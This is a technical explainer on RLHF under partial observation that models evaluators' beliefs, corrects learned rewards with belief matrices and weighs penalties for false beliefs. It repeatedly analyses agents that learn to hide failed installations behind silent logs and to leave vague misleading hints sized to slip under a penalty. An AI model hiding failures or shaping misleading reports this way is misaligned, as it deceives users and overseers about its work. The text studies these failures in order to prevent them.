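A calibrated user needs a correct view of the trained agent, but that agent depends on the belief model used to train it. Filan describes this to Emmons as an equilibrium problem, because the evaluator's beliefs have to match the agent that those beliefs produce.

In the installation example, suppose the reward is the user's estimate, CUDA has an even chance of installing, and r = 1. Hiding errors then increases the agent's expected reward whenever p_H, the probability the user gives to a hidden failure after a silent log, is below 5/6. Before release, a survey finds that p_H is 0.2. Training on that figure produces an agent that always tries the installation and always hides its failures. Every silent log now conceals a failure, so the correct p_H is 1. If users learn this and grade the next version accordingly, training produces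 an agent that logs everything. Without silent logs, there is no evidence about whether users' suspicion is still justified. New users who have never used a dishonest agent may start at 0.2 again, and retraining on their feedback would bring the hiding back.

Only values of p_H above 5/6 survive this loop, and they do so because the log that might contradict them never appears. A belief that survives isn't necessarily useful, since the same suspicion leads to pointless attempts when CUDA rarely installs.

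With a reward based on the user's estimate, the strategic suspicion that Emmons and his co-authors considered can deter an agent from hiding failures. A penalty for false beliefs reverses this advice. Take the squared error of the user's belief about whether the agent hid a failure, after a silent log:

| Assumed p_H | Error if the agent hid a failure | Error if it never tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
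| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the designer assumes a suspicious user, the agent receives almost no penalty for hiding a failure, because someone who already expects a hidden failure is not misled by one. A real user with a p_H of 0.1 would have an error of 0.81, but the agent would be penalised for an error of 0.01. Assuming a trusting user makes the penalty for hiding large. It may even make the assumption correct, since if the penalty stops the agent from hiding failures, a silent log means that the agent never tried. A designer who subtracts a belief penalty from a reward learned from feedback therefore cannot make both parts safer by assuming more suspicion.

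### What evaluators think the agent can do

Feedback also depends on how capable people think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer a clip of the car taking the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, training on her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

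The standard model of feedback adds up the rewards in each clip. A later alternative judges each action by how good it would be if the agent acted perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the evaluator expects from the agent. In their simplest case, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. If she thinks the agent will choose correctly with probability w, the risky action is worth

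10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

At w = 0.8 this is 6, so she prefers the risky action. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the true value is −2, and her feedback has trained it to take an action that loses on average. If she underestimates the agent, she steers it away from risks it could have handled.

When Dandekar and colleagues primed human evaluators with different ideas about the agent's abilities, the evaluators' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. In simulations, feedback from evaluators who assumed the agent was perfect often produced a worse agent. This paper, too, defines the ideal belief by its results, as the one that leads evaluators to give the feedback that produces the best agent after training.

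The paper also offers a bound on the trained agent's loss. If an evaluator misjudges one action by δ compared with the ideal belief, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ at γ = 0.9. The bound covers noiseless comparisons of single steps, and its proof assumes that the ideal belief gives the true value of each action, which the definition doesn't require. A belief that rates a disastrous action only slightly below a good one can still produce the best agent, but a tiny error could then reverse the ranking and cause a large loss.

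Anyone fitting a belief model to feedback should record what the evaluators heard about the agent beforehand, because judgements from people who thought the agent was a beginner may not carry over to users who think it is an expert.

### Beliefs fitted to behaviour

Instead of assuming how a person reasons, a designer can look for the beliefs that best explain what she does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start from the idea that someone who steers badly may be acting sensibly on a mistaken view of the controls. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability she gives to action a leading from state s to state s′. The value she sees in the action is

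Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the values of her next actions, and she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Most methods of this kind assume that T matches the real environment and fit the reward R to the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with a known R and fit T. Their algorithm searches for the T and Q that make the recorded actions most likely, with a penalty wherever the two violate the equation.

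With a single task, many versions of T fit equally well, including one in which every action leads straight to the goal, which makes any behaviour look sensible. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and require T to be the same in all of them. In some experiments they also limit T to outcomes that some available action can actually cause.

They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Unassisted players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the fitted T described a slower game than the real one. The software then used T to infer from each key press where the player was trying to go, and chose the action that would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that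 the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The better landings show that T predicted what players wanted, but not necessarily what they believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version, because the full calculation is too hard. Slow reactions could also produce similar behaviour. A penalty for false beliefs has to distinguish these cases from mistaken beliefs, since a true report can correct a mistaken idea of gravity but not slow reactions. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the person plays, and the fitted models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters. A user's beliefs about an agent's work are far more varied, and they change with each report.

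### Why behaviour does not separate beliefs from values

Known rewards are essential to this method. Suppose that after a silent log, a user runs her experiment 60 per cent of the time. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, running it must seem better to her than not running it by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Several combinations of values and beliefs produce that figure:

| Value to her if CUDA works | Value to her if it doesn't | Her belief that CUDA works |
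|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first row she is fairly confident that CUDA works and dislikes a failed run. In the second she has no idea whether CUDA works but barely minds if it doesn't. In the third she wants to see how her program runs without CUDA, and thinks CUDA is probably missing. If CUDA has failed, she is badly misled in the first case and mostly right in the third. Watching her make the same choice a thousand more times would measure the 60 per cent more precisely, but would not show which row describes her.

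Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether the first or third row is right, because the two are mirror images and neither is simpler. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues more broadly that a preference for simplicity cannot recover what people want when they may be choosing irrationally. Reddy and colleagues cite this work to explain one of their results. In a simulated navigation task, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

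A modeller can still infer a person's goal and beliefs together by adding assumptions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) multiplies the prior probabilities of a person's goal and beliefs by the probability of each action she took, given that goal and those beliefs. When two explanations fit the actions equally well, the one with the higher prior probability is judged more likely. The paper simplifies the calculation by assuming that the person knows the true state at every step. This is reasonable for someone who can see everything, but it rules out the false beliefs that an agent would be penalised for causing.

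The most direct solution is to fix the values by offering bets. If the user wins 1 when CUDA works and loses 2 when it doesn't, and cares about nothing else, her choices depend only on her belief and β. A second bet, with the same win but a loss of 1, makes it possible to estimate the two separately. With a belief of 0.8 and β = 1, she would accept the first bet 59.9 per cent of the time and the second 64.6 per cent. These rates are so close that a thousand choices on each bet would still leave a standard error of about 0.05 on her belief.

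### A language model as belief tracker

A language model can estimate what a user now believes from what she has read. This method needs no list of possible policies, and it can account for indirect implications, such as when a remark about many bathrooms suggests many bedrooms. Emmons proposed a very simple version to Filan, asking the model what the human would believe if the agent hid the error messages. This assumes that the model can predict people's beliefs accurately enough, which researchers have tested mostly with stories.

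In the classic test of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves the room, and Alice then moves the ball to a basket. A reader who keeps track of Bob's beliefs will predict that Bob will look for it in the box when he returns.

High scores on such tests can be misleading. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, examined eight theory-of-mind datasets and found that a program could exploit simple patterns in four of them. The questions in one of these, Hi-ToM, are about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. A rule that ignores all but the outermost character, and answers with the object's location when that character left, scores 95 per cent overall and 99 per cent on the most deeply nested questions. Questions about beliefs were especially prone to such shortcuts, more so than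 questions about intentions.

Training on the flawed data raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on one flawed dataset from 49.5 per cent to at least 93 per cent, but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 38.5 per cent to below 33. Training helped on data without known shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46 to 89 per cent on a set of stories called OpenToM.

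A test can avoid some of these problems by asking for all the beliefs in a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 895 short stories and asked them to list what each character believed, then to label a given list of beliefs in seven ways. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 for its list, on a measure that combines how many of the beliefs it listed were right with how many of the characters' beliefs it found. The best overall labelling accuracy was 86 per cent. Models had particular trouble labelling beliefs as private to one character, shared or public, with accuracies between 56 and 75 per cent. The most relevant label for a false-belief penalty is whether the belief is true, false or unknown, and the best model got 87 per cent of these right when given the whole story.

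The score of 61.6 is less reliable than it looks. Another language model wrote the reference answers, and its own lists scored 72.9 when compared with human annotators' lists on 21 stories. Scores also rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues changed the model that decided whether two beliefs matched. It is more certain that all the models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out who knew them.

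One consequence is what psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*, in which people who know something overestimate how many others know it. Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in her absence. A belief tracker risks this error whenever its prompt contains the true facts. Abdulhai and colleagues describe their set-up in two ways. In the main text, a separate model estimates the listener's beliefs from the dialogue and the listener's own information. In the caption to an example, the judge makes the estimates and also has the true facts. In the second version, access to those facts could bias the estimates and make a misled listener look well informed.

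A tracker can also fail in the opposite way, because one that reasons perfectly will not make the mistakes that people make. *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), includes a paper by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot on the curse of knowledge in language models, subtitled "Perfect Theory of Mind or Missing Human Biases?" The editors observe in their introduction that engineers treat a bias as an error to correct, while cognitive scientists use it to learn how the mind works. A designer of belief models should side with the cognitive scientists, because the model has to predict a user's conclusions even when they are unreasonable.

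Simulated users can help train models to track beliefs better, because the simulator keeps a record of what the user believes. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user had a changing record of goals, moods and judgements. An assistant that could see this record wrote helpful replies, and other models then learned to imitate those replies without seeing the record. One of the tests, BigToM, uses pairs of stories in which a character notices a change in one story but not in the other, and a model must get her belief right in both.

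| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 43.3% |

A third model, OLMo-3-7B, got worse by 8.2 points. These are small models, and GPT-5-mini scored 93.5 per cent on the same test without this training, so current frontier models probably make few mistakes on stories of this kind. The test doesn't measure whether they can predict what a hurried user concludes from a 300-line log. Wang and colleagues say the entries in their simulator are "not measurements of a real user's mental state", so a tracker trained on them learns what simulated people believe.

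### Asking people and checking the model

The method with the fewest assumptions is to ask the user for her probability that CUDA works. Paying her more the smaller her squared error gives her a reason to answer truthfully. But a question such as "Did the agent hide any errors?" can change her beliefs by making her suspicious of a silent log she had taken at face value. It helps to ask after she has made her decision and to include the question among several others. Asking enough people is also expensive. If answers typically vary by 0.3 from person to person, it takes about 140 people to estimate the average belief in one case to within 0.05. Direct questions are therefore most useful for fitting and testing a model that estimates beliefs without asking each time.

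The human checks in the studies above answer other questions. Abdulhai and colleagues' annotators rated how deceptive a dialogue was, Bawatneh and colleagues' read the minds of characters in stories, and Wang and colleagues' judged whether simulated conversations were coherent. To find out whether a belief model describes users, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases in which somebody has established the truth. Include honest reports, selective ones, silence and plain falsehoods.
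2. Show each participant only what a user would see, with the same introduction to the agent that users get. Let her make a decision with known stakes, then ask for her probabilities. If her decisions and her stated probabilities disagree, find out why before trusting either.
3. Run the belief model on the same cases without the true answers. Then run it again with them. If its estimates move towards the truth, it suffers from the curse of knowledge.
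4. Compare its estimates with the answers of people whose data played no part in fitting it. It should beat two crude alternatives, one in which the user's belief never changes and one in which she believes every claim.
5. Look separately at the cases in which people were misled. A model that underestimates their confidence there will charge the agent too little, even if it is accurate on average.
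6. Train the agent, collect new cases from the trained version and repeat the test, because users' beliefs about the old agent may not fit the new one.

Some of the error in step 4 is unavoidable, because people who see the same log disagree. If five users give a false statement probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their average is 0.7. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.072, of which 0.04 comes from missing the average and 0.032 from the spread, which no single prediction can remove. The spread also affects the penalty, which is 0.49 for the average belief but averages 0.52 over the five users and is 0.81 for the most trusting of them. If the most trusting users also check least, the designer may want to base the penalty on their beliefs instead of the average.

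## Using the belief model to correct a reward learned from feedback

Suppose a person's screen swaps red and blue without her knowing. An agent paints walls, and she keeps choosing the blue ones, which she believes are red. Standard RLHF would produce a reward that favours blue, but someone who knows about the screen would conclude that she likes red. Emmons gives Filan a version of this case to explain how a belief model can correct a reward learned from feedback. The designer treats each judgement as being about what the person believed had happened, not what did happen. If this succeeds, the agent no longer gets any reward for hiding a failed installation.

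### From choices back to values

Lang and colleagues define the *belief matrix* B with one row for each observation the person might make and one column for each possible history. The entry in row o and column h, B(h | o), is the probability she gives to h after seeing o, so each row adds up to 1. If the column G lists the true return of every history, the product BG lists the return she estimates after each observation. In the wall example, the row for a red wall is (0, 1) and for a blue wall (1, 0). If red is worth 1 to her and blue 0, BG is 0 for the red wall and 1 for the blue wall.

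Her choices reveal the differences between the entries of BG, which standard RLHF treats as differences in true return. The corrected method uses these differences to solve for G. Lang and colleagues fit a reward for each state by logistic regression, as in ordinary RLHF, but predict each choice from the learned returns averaged over the histories she considers possible. The designer has to know B and β, and usually also what the evaluator saw.

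Lang and colleagues work through a case with two outcomes, which we can picture as a backup that either finishes, worth 2, or doesn't, worth −1. The user sees only a status light, which shows the right colour two times in three. She thinks both outcomes equally likely beforehand, so a green light leaves her 2/3 sure that the backup finished, and a red one 1/3. Her estimates are therefore 1 for green and 0 for red. Two equations with two unknowns then recover the true values:

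(2/3)x + (1/3)y = 1 and (1/3)x + (2/3)y = 0, so x = 2 and y = −1

An algorithm that is given data on which backups finished but ignores the light greatly underestimates the value of finishing. At β = 1, the user picks the finished backup only 58 per cent of the time, so the algorithm estimates that finishing is worth 0.31 more than not finishing, when the real difference is 3. If the designer also added a penalty of 0.5 for computing time, the agent would skip the backup.

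### What the feedback cannot reveal

The equations don't always have a single solution. Emmons reduces the CUDA installation to three outcomes: a success, which the log shows, and an early stop and a hidden failure, which both leave a silent log. Take a user who gives a hidden failure a probability of 1/6 after a silent log. Each row of this table is a possible set of values for her:

| | Success | Early stop | Hidden failure | Her estimate for a silent log |
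|---|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 11 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Alternative A | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative B | 11 | −3 | 15 | 0 |

All three rows predict the same choices, so further comparisons would not help the designer tell them apart. An agent trained on alternative B would prefer a hidden failure to a success.

Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if it predicts all the person's choices correctly. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

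G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. It must leave every estimate unchanged, so BG′ = 0, and it must itself be a sum of rewards for single states, as G is. The constant is harmless, as in ordinary RLHF. The set of all possible G′ is the *ambiguity*, and the feedback determines the return up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

Changing what the user observes can remove the ambiguity even if she never finds out how an attempt ended. Suppose she can see whether the agent tried to install CUDA but not whether it succeeded. She thinks that an attempt fails 10 per cent of the time on a new machine and 40 per cent on an old one, so she values the two attempts at 9.4 and 4.6. Raising the failure rate by 30 percentage points lowers her estimate by 4.8, so a success must be worth 16 more than a failure. She can now also tell attempts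 from early stops, and her choices between them supply the remaining difference. As Emmons explains to Filan, this method requires beliefs that mix the outcomes in different proportions. If she expected the same failure rate on both machines, her feedback would reveal only the average value of an attempt.

The condition that returns are sums of state rewards can also resolve the ambiguity, as it does in the NumPy example. Quiet success and stopping after Python leave the same silent log, but the user sees two kinds of failure in full, one before Python is installed and one after. Comparing the first kind with doing nothing shows that a failed attempt lowers the return by 1. Adding 1 to the return of the second kind therefore gives the value of Python alone. A user who gives quiet success a probability of 0.1 values the silent log at 0.5 more than Python alone, so NumPy must be worth 0.5/0.1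 = 5.

The reward remains ambiguous in the full CUDA example, partly because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits her choices as well as 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. With the second pair of rewards, the agent would learn to suppress errors even though the designer had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

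Correcting for beliefs can even lead to a worse choice than standard RLHF. Suppose outcomes a and b look the same and are both worth 0, while c looks different and is worth 1. Standard RLHF estimates all three correctly and chooses c. If the person thinks a and b are equally likely, values of 2 for a, −2 for b and 1 for c also fit the feedback under the corrected method, and an agent trained on those values chooses a. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among compatible return functions, or how it could act conservatively.

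Simple caution would not be enough. In the CUDA example, an agent that judged each policy by the lowest return compatible with the feedback would skip the drivers and let the CUDA installation visibly fail. That policy has a true return of −5, but it is the only one whose return the feedback determines. To avoid this, the designer would have to limit how extreme the rewards can be.

### Results with a simulated evaluator

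Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four settings of the two installation examples, with r = 1. A simulated evaluator followed the belief matrix exactly, and the program received her exact choice probabilities instead of sampled choices. The table gives the learned policies, with their true returns in brackets.

| Example | User's belief | Standard RLHF | With the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
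| CUDA, installs half the time | p_H = 0.5 | Suppresses errors (3) | Suppresses errors (3) |
| CUDA, installs one time in ten | p_H = 0.9 | Tries and logs (−2.5) | Stops after the drivers (1) |
| NumPy, installs half the time | p_D = 0.9 | Stops after Python (0) | Installs quietly (2) |
| NumPy, installs half the time | p_D = 0.1 | Installs with a verbose log (1.5) | Installs quietly (2) |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected method found it in three. Its one failure, in the first row, fits the theory because the CUDA example is ambiguous. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. So the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The experiment shows that the algebra works in a program, but it doesn't test whether anyone can write down a belief matrix for real people.

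### Errors in the belief matrix

The NumPy example also shows that the correction is most sensitive to errors in the matrix when the user hardly believes in the outcome whose value the designer is trying to infer. The sceptical user's p_D is 0.1. If the designer believes it is 0.15, the calculation gives NumPy a value of 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, instead of 5. The user can see that a success with a verbose log is worth 4, so this error of five percentage points is enough to make the agent go back to filling the log. With the trusting user, whose p_D is 0.9, the silent log is worth 4.5 more than Python alone. Dividing 4.5 by any probability gives at least 4.5, so no error in p_D would make the agent choose the verbose log.

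Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues gives a general guarantee for small errors. Suppose the ambiguity is zero and the designer's matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, measured by the matrix norm (the most that the difference can stretch a list of returns). If ρ is small enough, the inferred return G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖G‖ is the length of G as a vector, and Q depends on the true matrix and grows when the matrix is hard to invert. The error in the average return of any policy has the same bound.

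The bound is very loose in practice. For the backup with the status light, the formula in the paper's appendix gives Q = 981, so with ρ = 0.01 the inferred return could be wrong by almost ten times the size of the true one. A simpler bound in the same appendix, which applies to square matrices like this one, allows an error of 18 per cent. The actual error in the inferred return is about 3 per cent if the designer takes the user to be 67.2 per cent sure when she is 66.7 per cent sure, a mistake that corresponds to ρ = 0.01. The theorem does show that a small enough mistake about beliefs causes only a small mistake about values. But it does not apply when there is ambiguity, and people who read the same log can differ in how sure they are by far more than a few percentage points.

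### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix for a real task would need a column for every possible course of events, and nobody who reads a log of a thousand lines assigns a probability to each. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with *features*, which are properties that a person cares about, such as whether a program runs. Let λᵢ(h) be how strongly feature i is present in history h, εᵢ(o) how strongly she believes it to be present after seeing o, and Rᵢ the value she puts on it. Then

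true return of h = Σ λᵢ(h) Rᵢ

estimated return of o = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

The same values Rᵢ appear in both lines, so the designer can learn them from her judgements and then apply them to the features that were really there.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The numbers show how strongly each story has four features, followed by her rating:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
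|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are therefore enough to predict what she will think of any other story. This depends on the strong assumptions that nothing else about a story matters to her, that the features' values add up, and that she can put a number on her enjoyment.

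Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the return. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that it is enough for the true features of every possible history to be a weighted sum of the feature lists that the person has at some point believed she was seeing. In another of their examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. She never believes that she is looking at a vulnerability, so her ratings are consistent with any value for one, including a large positive value. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she notices, makes the model complete even though she still misses the first one. So she can miss some flaws, as long as she sometimes catches flaws of each kind and the designer knows which ones she missed.

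Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. If the designer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three of Alice's ratings are enough.

### Covering an unknown belief model

No designer has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask what a substitute for the person's real belief model would need. One model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can produce. They prove that if the substitute covers the real model and is also complete, then any values that fit the person's feedback in the substitute give the true return (Theorem 3.2). The substitute needn't describe how the person thinks. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, so a very flexible substitute can cover any belief model yet leave the true return undetermined.

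They propose building such a substitute from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. The network's internal activity takes the place of the list of features:

1. Give the network what the person saw, and record its internal activity.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts her judgements from that activity.
3. Give the network the full record of what happened, and apply the same function to get the true return.

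The method requires each of the person's concepts to correspond to a linear function of the network's activity. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activity into features that people can interpret, gives some reason to expect that they do.

In step 1 the network must also misunderstand whatever the evaluator misunderstands, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of the proposal. This is easiest to achieve when the information is missing from what she saw, because then the network can't recover it either. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model reads only what the evaluator read. If she saw the evidence but didn't understand it, a capable network may still detect what she missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and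 less capable version of it. They warn that a network can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its internal activity still represents the truth. The belief tracker would then suffer from the curse of knowledge, and its answers would not reveal the problem.

Another gap arises when people compare outputs instead of rating them, because comparisons determine returns only up to a constant. This is harmless if the total strength of the features is the same for every input, but a network's activity has no fixed total, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

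Lang and Forré's paper is entirely theoretical and leaves testing the proposal to later work. Reddy and colleagues' software improved players' landings in the game Lunar Lander, which is some evidence that a similar idea can work with people. But the game had simple physics and known goals, and the fitted beliefs were about the controls rather than an agent's hidden actions.

### Judging after the consequences are known

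A designer can also change what the evaluator knows instead of modelling what she believes. In *hindsight feedback*, she judges the agent's work after she has seen its results. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, ratings given after customers had used the products could have reflected purchases that turned out badly.

In the NumPy example, hindsight can replace the belief model. A user who tries to load NumPy before grading the agent discovers whether it is there. Her estimates then equal the true returns, and installing NumPy quietly comes out best, with no belief matrix at all. She may not always get round to it, however. Suppose she tries NumPy before grading in a share u of cases and otherwise trusts the silent log, with p_D = 0.9. If the agent's reward is her average grade, it compares

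stopping after Python: 4.5(1 − u)

installing quietly: 1.75 + 0.25u

and does the work only if u is above 0.58. Occasional hindsight is not enough to outweigh her trust in the log.

Hindsight helps less in the CUDA example. If the user sees a silent log and then finds that CUDA doesn't work, she still can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Grading later could help her tell the two apart only if the failed attempt had damaged something else on the computer and she noticed before grading. For some work, such as long-term investment advice, the consequences take years to appear, and the harm is done before anyone can grade the work. A simulation could show an evaluator the likely consequences sooner, but her feedback would be only as good as the simulation.

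Hindsight and belief models can work together, because anything that informs the evaluator adds rows to the belief matrix. In the simplified CUDA example, an audit that exposes one hidden failure would add a row in which she is certain of that failure, and this is enough to rule out alternatives A and B. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on full observation, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial observation. Emmons points to tools that let evaluators examine what an agent did on a computer, though these cost developers money and take evaluators' time.

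The agent could also ask the user whether she would rather it tried and failed or didn't try at all. A learner that models her beliefs can use her answer to correct its reward. Emmons expects standard RLHF to make no use of her answer, because it learns only from how good the whole episode looked to her.

### Correct rewards and false beliefs

Even a perfect correction changes only the agent's estimate of what the user values. In the setting where CUDA installs one time in ten, the corrected agent stops after installing the drivers, which is the best policy, but the user again underestimates the return by 5.4. The agent trained by standard RLHF avoided this error by doing worse work. In the NumPy example with the sceptical user, the correction raises the true return from 1.5 to 2 but also raises her average underestimation from 0 to 2.25.

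An agent with the true reward is still indifferent to these false beliefs unless they affect the return, so a designer who wants the user to know what happened has to add a term to the objective for the user's beliefs.

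## Writing the penalty and setting its weight

The simplest such term is a charge for the user's error. Let D(φ, b) be the falsity of her belief b when the truth is φ, measured by absolute error, squared error or the log score. The agent's reward becomes

R = R_task − λ · D(φ, b)

where the penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of false belief costs. With λ at 12 and an absolute error of 0.6, the agent loses 7.2.

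In reinforcement learning, the reward normally depends on the current state and action. Two runs can leave a computer in the same state but the user with different beliefs, because the agent sent her different messages. The designer therefore expands the state from s to the pair (s, b), where b is the user's beliefs, and uses the belief model to update b after each message. In the dialogue study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the speaker's state includes the facts, the listener's beliefs, the listener's available actions and what the listener assumes about the speaker. The agent doesn't have to see b. During training, it can choose its words based on the conversation so far, while a separate program estimates the listener's beliefs and computes the penalty.

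### Earlier rewards that depend on beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state. The agent keeps a belief about the state and values an action by averaging ordinary state rewards, weighted by that belief. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues point out in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that this is too narrow for some tasks. For example, a robot that has to find out where an object is can succeed without ever seeing it, by searching every other place. A reward based on states and actions can't express that goal unless the state includes the robot's whole history. Their *ρ-POMDP* lets the reward be a function ρ(b, a) of the agent's belief and action, and ρ may combine ordinary rewards with a measure of uncertainty. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) writes such a combination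 as a state reward plus a second part, weighted by λ, that can depend on the beliefs before and after a step.

These rewards concern the agent's own belief, and a designer cannot simply apply them to someone else's. If the agent's belief b is calibrated, its expected squared error is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

which is also a measure of its uncertainty, highest at b = 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. Rewarding certainty then rewards accuracy. A user who is certain of a falsehood also scores zero on b(1 − b), but her actual squared error is 1. An agent rewarded for making her certain could convince her of anything.

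The penalty on false beliefs is easier to handle mathematically than a general ρ-POMDP. According to *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026), a ρ-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP whenever the reward is linear in the agent's belief. Once the user's belief is part of the state, −λD(φ, b) is a state reward. An agent that is unsure of φ or b averages the penalty over the possibilities, and this average is linear in the agent's belief, so the usual training algorithms need no change.

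Economists came to rewards that depend on other people's beliefs through emotions. In the *psychological games* that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989, a player's payoff depends on what happens and on the beliefs she held at the start. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, give the example of Abi, who takes a taxi and feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. With wealth w, a tip of m and an expected tip of μ, her utility is

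w − m − 2 · max(μ − m, 0)

Each dollar she withholds from μ saves her $1 but makes her feel guilt equivalent to losing $2, so she tips exactly μ. If the guilt weight were below 1, she would tip nothing. The weight on a false-belief penalty has the same kind of threshold.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg extend the theory to beliefs that change during the game and to other players' beliefs. In their main example, Ann decides whether to trust Bob with some money. If she does, he can share it, for a payoff of 2, or grab it, for a payoff of 4 − 5α, where α is the probability that Ann assigned to his sharing. Bob can't see α, so he estimates it and shares if his estimate is above 0.4. An agent with a penalty for false beliefs is in much the same position, because its penalty also depends on a belief that it can only estimate.

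A payoff that depends on beliefs doesn't have to favour true ones. Another of their examples is a doctor who cares about both his patient's health and her anxiety. The best treatment would reveal to her how ill she is, which gives him a reason to prescribe a worse one. The false-belief penalty avoids this problem because it depends on how the belief compares with the truth, however pleasant the belief is.

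### How large the weight must be

Suppose an installation would have been worth 10 to the user, but it failed and is worth 0. If the agent shows her the error, she knows this. If it hides the error, the empty log leaves her 60 per cent sure that the installation succeeded. An agent whose reward is her estimate gets 6 for hiding the error and 0 for showing it. The penalty deters hiding if

λ > gain from hiding / increase in falsity

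With absolute error, the penalty outweighs the agent's gain when λ > 6/0.6 = 10. This threshold doesn't depend on her belief b, because the gain is 10b and the penalty is λb. With squared error the condition is λ > 10/b, and with the log score it is λ > 10b/(−ln(1 − b)).

| Her belief after an empty log | Absolute error | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 9.49 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 33.3 | 8.41 |
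| 0.6 | 10 | 16.7 | 6.55 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 | 3.91 |

Squared error charges very little for small false beliefs, so they escape. The log score never needs a weight above 10.

An agent that writes its own reports can often choose how strong an impression to give. With squared error and λ at 16.7, it gains nothing from an empty log, but a vaguer hint that leaves the user 30 per cent sure brings a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1.5. The agent does best when her belief in the falsehood is b = 5/λ, so keeping that belief down to 1 per cent takes a weight of 500. The problem is milder with the logarithmic score. A weight of 6.55 deters the empty log, but the agent still gains from a hint that leaves her about 35 per cent sure, and the weight must be at least 10 before no hint benefits it.

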